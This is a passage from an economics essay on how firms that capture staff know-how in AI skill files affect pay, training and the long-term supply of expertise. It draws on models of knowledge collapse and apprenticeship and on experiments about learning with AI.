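| Different kinds of knowledge | Long-serving staff lose pay where firms train models on detailed records of their work, but not where firms only buy chatbots |
| Slow adoption | Losses are already large in the few firms that do this, and the national average falls as more firms join them |
| Late adjustment of pay | Bonuses and the starting pay of successors fall before the salaries of existing staff |
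| Weaker models | Losses appear or grow after a firm switches to a better model, even if its records stay the same |

The data should also separate years with the current employer from years in the occupation. If firms are mainly using models to copy firm-specific knowledge, an extra year at the same firm should add less to pay than it used to, while experience that is useful elsewhere should keep its value. If models are replacing general skills, which might include spotting forged invoices, experience should lose value even for people who change employers.

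A more direct test would be to repeat Jäger and colleagues' study of unexpected worker deaths, in which coworkers' pay rose because the firm could not easily replace the person who had died. Researchers could compare recent deaths in firms that had trained a model on the dead worker's work with deaths in similar firms that hadn't. If the model had captured what made the person hard to replace, coworkers' raises should be smaller in the firms that had trained one.

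## If know-how can be copied, who will keep producing it?

Suppose the firm extracts everything useful from the accounts specialist's records, and then she leaves. For a few months the skill file catches as many bad invoices as she did. Then the haulier installs a new billing system, the steel supplier merges with a competitor, and fraudsters start to copy a letterhead that used to be safe. Some of the file is now wrong because it contains only what she knew when she left, and she is no longer there to notice.

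### How quickly the rules go out of date

If 15% of the cases the file covers change each year and nobody updates it, the share it still handles correctly after t years is 0.85^t. That is 85% after one year, 61% after three and 44% after five.

Suppose an accurate file prevents €60,000 of wrong payments a year, and replacing the specialist with a junior clerk saves €25,000 a year in pay. Outdated rules then cost the firm €9,000 in the first year and about €28,700 in the fourth, which is more than the annual saving. But the firm's total savings exceed its total losses until the seventh year. A finance director who left after five years would probably remember the replacement as a success.

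Regular corrections change the result a lot. If d is the share of cases that change each year, and r is the share of outdated rules that somebody then finds and corrects, the share of cases handled correctly eventually settles at

r / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − r))

If 15% of the rules go out of date each year (d = 15%), correcting half of the outdated rules annually keeps 87% of the file right, while correcting a tenth keeps only 43% right. The firm may not need the specialist full-time, but it needs someone who can tell when a rule has stopped working, and a clerk who has only ever followed the file may not be able to.

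### Advice that removes the reason to learn

The clerk may also have little reason to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives people answers they would otherwise have to work out. In the model, good decisions need general knowledge, such as how payment fraud works, and context-specific knowledge, such as what this haulier usually charges. Someone who knows the haulier's prices but doesn't understand invoices can't make a good decision.

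People learn how to solve their own problems and gain knowledge that others can use through the same effort. When an accountant works out why a bill looks odd, she solves her own problem and also learns something about fraud that other accountants could use. Most of the benefit of that lesson goes to them, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

AI advises her on the particular case. The better its advice, the less she gains by working the case out herself, so she learns less and adds less to what accountants in general know. Meanwhile the world keeps changing. In the model, people's uncertainty about general facts (the variance of their estimates) develops like this:

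uncertainty next period = 1 / (1 / uncertainty now + new learning) + drift

Suppose uncertainty starts at 1 and drift adds 0.5 to it each period. Learning of 1 per period keeps uncertainty at 1. If learning halves, uncertainty rises to about 1.28 and stays there. If learning stops, uncertainty rises by 0.5 every period without limit.

Which of these happens depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for it. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by about a third. Below 4, AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't destroy it. Above 4, if general knowledge falls too far, it keeps shrinking towards zero, because learning is less rewarding when people have less general knowledge to combine it with. If the AI's advice is accurate enough, this happens however much people knew at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.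 They find that moderately accurate advice can make people better off in the long run, while very accurate advice makes them worse off.

The model is purely theoretical, and nobody knows the elasticity for office work. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that collapse is less likely in professions with mandatory training, where people can't easily cut back on learning. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for relying on an unmeasured elasticity and assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge. It also cites a 25% decline in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the model, but programmers may simply be taking their easier questions to AI.

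Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that produces new general knowledge, as it can in games and formal proofs, where a program can check the result. General knowledge then no longer disappears completely, but better AI advice still reduces it unless AI can fully replace human learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that their model leaves out overlapping generations, and that including them would make it more or less stable, depending on what older people pass on. This is a serious omission for workplaces, where older colleagues do much of the teaching.

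The model also takes the AI's context-specific advice as given. In the accounts department, the AI's advice about the haulier comes from the specialist's decisions, so that advice would also get worse if she stopped learning. The model therefore describes the accounting profession better than it describes one firm's skill file.

### When routine work no longer pays for training

The specialist learned her job while matching invoices to delivery notes, which somebody had to do anyway. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, study how juniors do routine work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of law firms that charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training. Rayo says in Martinez (2026), *Are Apprentices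 an Endangered Species?*, that apprentices are losing what they exchange for knowledge.

But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which makes training more valuable. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects using the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

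A simplified version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid, can leave at any time, and values income a year from now about 18% less than income today. With one year of training left, she will leave if she can already earn more than 82% of a trained person's pay elsewhere. With two years left, the limit is 67%. The firm therefore has to teach her gradually. A longer training period gives the firm more years of her work but requires her to start with less skill. The firm gains most if she starts at 1/e, or 37%, of a trained person's output and trains for five years.

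AI that can produce only 30% of that output doesn't affect this plan. If it can produce 60%, her work is worth something to the firm only once she can produce more than that, so she has to start at that level.

| AI's output as a share of a trained person's | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 5 years | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.6 years | 1.5 |
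| 90% | 1.1 | 6 months | 0.5 |

In the last row, even modest training costs could lead the firm to stop taking trainees. But if AI also doubled what a trained person could produce, the ratio would rise to 2.2 and training would last about four years.

Garicano links this to an older problem identified by the economist Gary Becker, that firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a competitor can hire the person afterwards. Trainees used to cover the cost by doing routine work before they left. Without that work, our firm might stop teaching clerks to recognise forgeries, a skill any employer would value. It would still have good reason to teach them about the haulier, because no competitor would pay for that knowledge.

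### When beginners learn from weaker teachers

Even if firms keep hiring beginners, fewer beginners may work with the best experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this in an economy where people work first as novices and then as experts. A novice who works beside an expert acquires the expert's skill. Each expert needs more than one novice, so the best experts' methods spread. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so they can offer only their labour in exchange for a place beside an expert.

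Automating routine tasks raises output immediately, because machines do them better, and because the novices whom the best experts no longer need become available to weaker ones. But these novices then learn less, and have less to teach when they become experts. In the long run, output grows by this factor each period:

growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

Here θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's example, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, but its growth falls from 30% to 10% per period. By the third period, output is lower than it would have been without automation. If a period is about ten years, as Ide's figures suggest, a firm or government would have little warning.

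Every novice in this example still has a job, so counting entry-level jobs, as studies of the recent fall in young people's hiring do, would miss the problem. Researchers would have to find out who the novices work for. Ide has only anecdotal reports that graduates are moving to less prestigious firms.

In the model, automation can also help novices if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating work that involves no contact with an expert doesn't harm learning. A clerk who spends all day typing in invoice numbers learns nothing from the specialist, so he loses little if software takes over the typing, provided the firm gives him better work. Ide's main results also assume that AI doesn't teach, so the results depend on how much people learn from working with it.

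### Do people learn when they work with AI?

The most relevant experiment lasted three months and involved 133 patent lawyers. According to its registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, raters didn't know which lawyers had used AI. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, report that AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the benefit lasted mainly among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average. If the same happened in accounts departments, clerks using AI would produce good work for years without learning enough to replace the specialist.

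Some studies found that people learned less with AI. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with AI help scored about 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. In another experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who used an unrestricted AI tutor got 48% better marks in practice than the other students, but 17% worse marks in an exam without it. A tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss.

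Experienced people may lose skills too. After some doctors began routinely using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. The AI was also an image detector, not a language model.

Other experiments found the opposite. In Lira (2025), people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test the next day than those who practised without it. Reyes found that students who had used ordinary generative AI still benefited a week later, and that their writing had improved more if they had used it to explain ideas than if it had written text for them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI on a business problem did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and some did modestly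 better. Those questions came immediately afterwards and were about the same problem, so the results don't show whether anyone had gained a lasting skill.

Most of these results make sense if people learn by thinking a problem through and AI sometimes does the thinking for them. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) tested this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Making AI help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and people who asked did worse after the researchers took it away. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. People who find puzzles hard may ask for more help and learn less, although the researchers tried to account for differences in initial ability.

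The customer-support workers who kept some of their improvement when their tool failed had always had to diagnose customers' problems themselves. A clerk who clicks "approve" under an AI agent's recommendation has much less to think about.

Most of the evidence covers minutes, days or weeks, and the participants were often learning things already in textbooks. None of these studies tested whether someone working with AI learns to notice that an invoice looks wrong, a skill that took the specialist years to develop.

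A firm could have the clerk decide on some invoices before seeing the agent's recommendation. If he spent ten minutes on each of 20 difficult invoices a month, this would take 40 hours a year and cost about €1,200 at €30 an hour, compared with the €9,000 that outdated rules cost in the first year of the earlier example. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models the same trade-off, in which practice reduces output now but builds skill, while a worker who is less skilled than the AI gets worse if he leaves the work to it. If the AI is highly reliable, he also rarely gets to practise taking over when it fails.

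### Could agents keep the knowledge up to date?

An agent that processes invoices also gains experience of which suppliers complain, which bills lead to credit notes and which recommendations the clerk overrules. But suppliers rarely mention overpayments, so it would learn more slowly to stop paying bad invoices than to stop holding good ones.

The firm could correct this imbalance by paying an auditor to check 200 randomly chosen paid invoices a year. If 1% of paid invoices were wrong, the auditor would find about two. Two errors would be enough to show that the file is getting worse, but not to discover many new rules. Checking invoices from suppliers that have recently changed something would probably work better. An agent could select these invoices, ring the suppliers and draft new rules, so maintaining the file might take much less human work than creating it.

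Sharing between firms would help with rare frauds. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people are always better off when what they learn is pooled more effectively. But in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI trained on local or topic-specific data improves learning, while replacing several such systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. This is a reason to keep separate files for separate trades rather than expect one general model to capture what is normal for both foundries and florists.

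Firms can also pay for the know-how they need. If the packaging-machinery firm starts losing €28,700 a year to outdated rules and notices the loss, it has a strong reason to hire or train somebody who can update them. AI developers already pay experts for worked examples, which rewards general skill. The risk that nobody will produce new know-how is greatest where firms don't notice their losses, or where one employer pays for training that benefits another.

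### What each remedy would restore

The main proposals address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Incentive it restores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for contributed know-how | Workers gain by finding and sharing new rules | It is often unclear whose know-how the model used |
| A right to take a personal model along | Workers gain by teaching a model they can use elsewhere | Employers gain less by helping to build it |
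| Protected training posts | Firms can afford beginners whose routine work has lost its value | Someone has to pay, and the trainee may leave |
| Limits on recording | Workers can use what they learn without giving the firm a copy | The firm loses more when somebody leaves |

A single payment for the specialist's skill file would reward her for what she already knows, but give her no reason to keep learning. The firm could instead pay her €200 a year for the haulier rule for as long as the rule catches double bills. When the haulier changes its billing system, she would have to find the new pattern to keep the money. The firm would need to pay for losses prevented rather than the number of rules, or she might write redundant rules about the same haulier.

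A personal model would give her a reason to record her general methods, such as how she checks a new letterhead, because they would still be useful to her in another job. The model would have to leave out the firm's confidential information. It would also make Becker's problem worse, because a competitor that hired her would get her skill and the model her old employer had helped to train. Firms might respond by giving staff less time to improve their models.

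Training posts deal more directly with the shortage of future experts. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* recommends posts like those of junior doctors, who learn by treating patients under supervision and gradually get more independence. Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs while staff receive certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share the cost of training. Trainees could also accept lower pay afterwards or take out loans, but Martinez notes that they would then bear the cost themselves.

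Ide's model suggests that governments should subsidise entry-level jobs alongside the best experts, rather than entry-level jobs in general. Ide also mentions taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work. These would preserve the routine work that juniors do in exchange for training, but people would then do some things that machines do better. A subsidy for learning seems preferable where governments can tell good training from bad.

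Limits on recording would protect the specialist's bargaining position, which gives her a reason to develop know-how that the firm will pay for. Chinese workers use tools to make their skill files useless, which suggests that some people already hold back when they expect to be copied. But strict limits would also keep useful knowledge from colleagues and reduce the pooling of knowledge that helps everyone in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. They also wouldn't help a clerk who has nobody to learn from.

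Acemoglu and colleagues consider capping the accuracy of AI's context-specific advice, after a temporary ban if general knowledge has already fallen too far. This would restore people's reason to work things out themselves, but only by deliberately giving them worse advice. In the model, when general knowledge can collapse and very large communities pool what they learn, the best level of accuracy is at least 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a regulator would have to get close to that level without knowing where it is.

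The packaging-machinery firm would probably benefit most from a training post if it started one a year or two before the specialist left. The clerk could decide on difficult invoices first, then compare his decisions with hers and the agent's and ask her about the differences. If the firm waits until she has gone, it may no longer employ anyone who can find new rules, even if it offers to pay for them.
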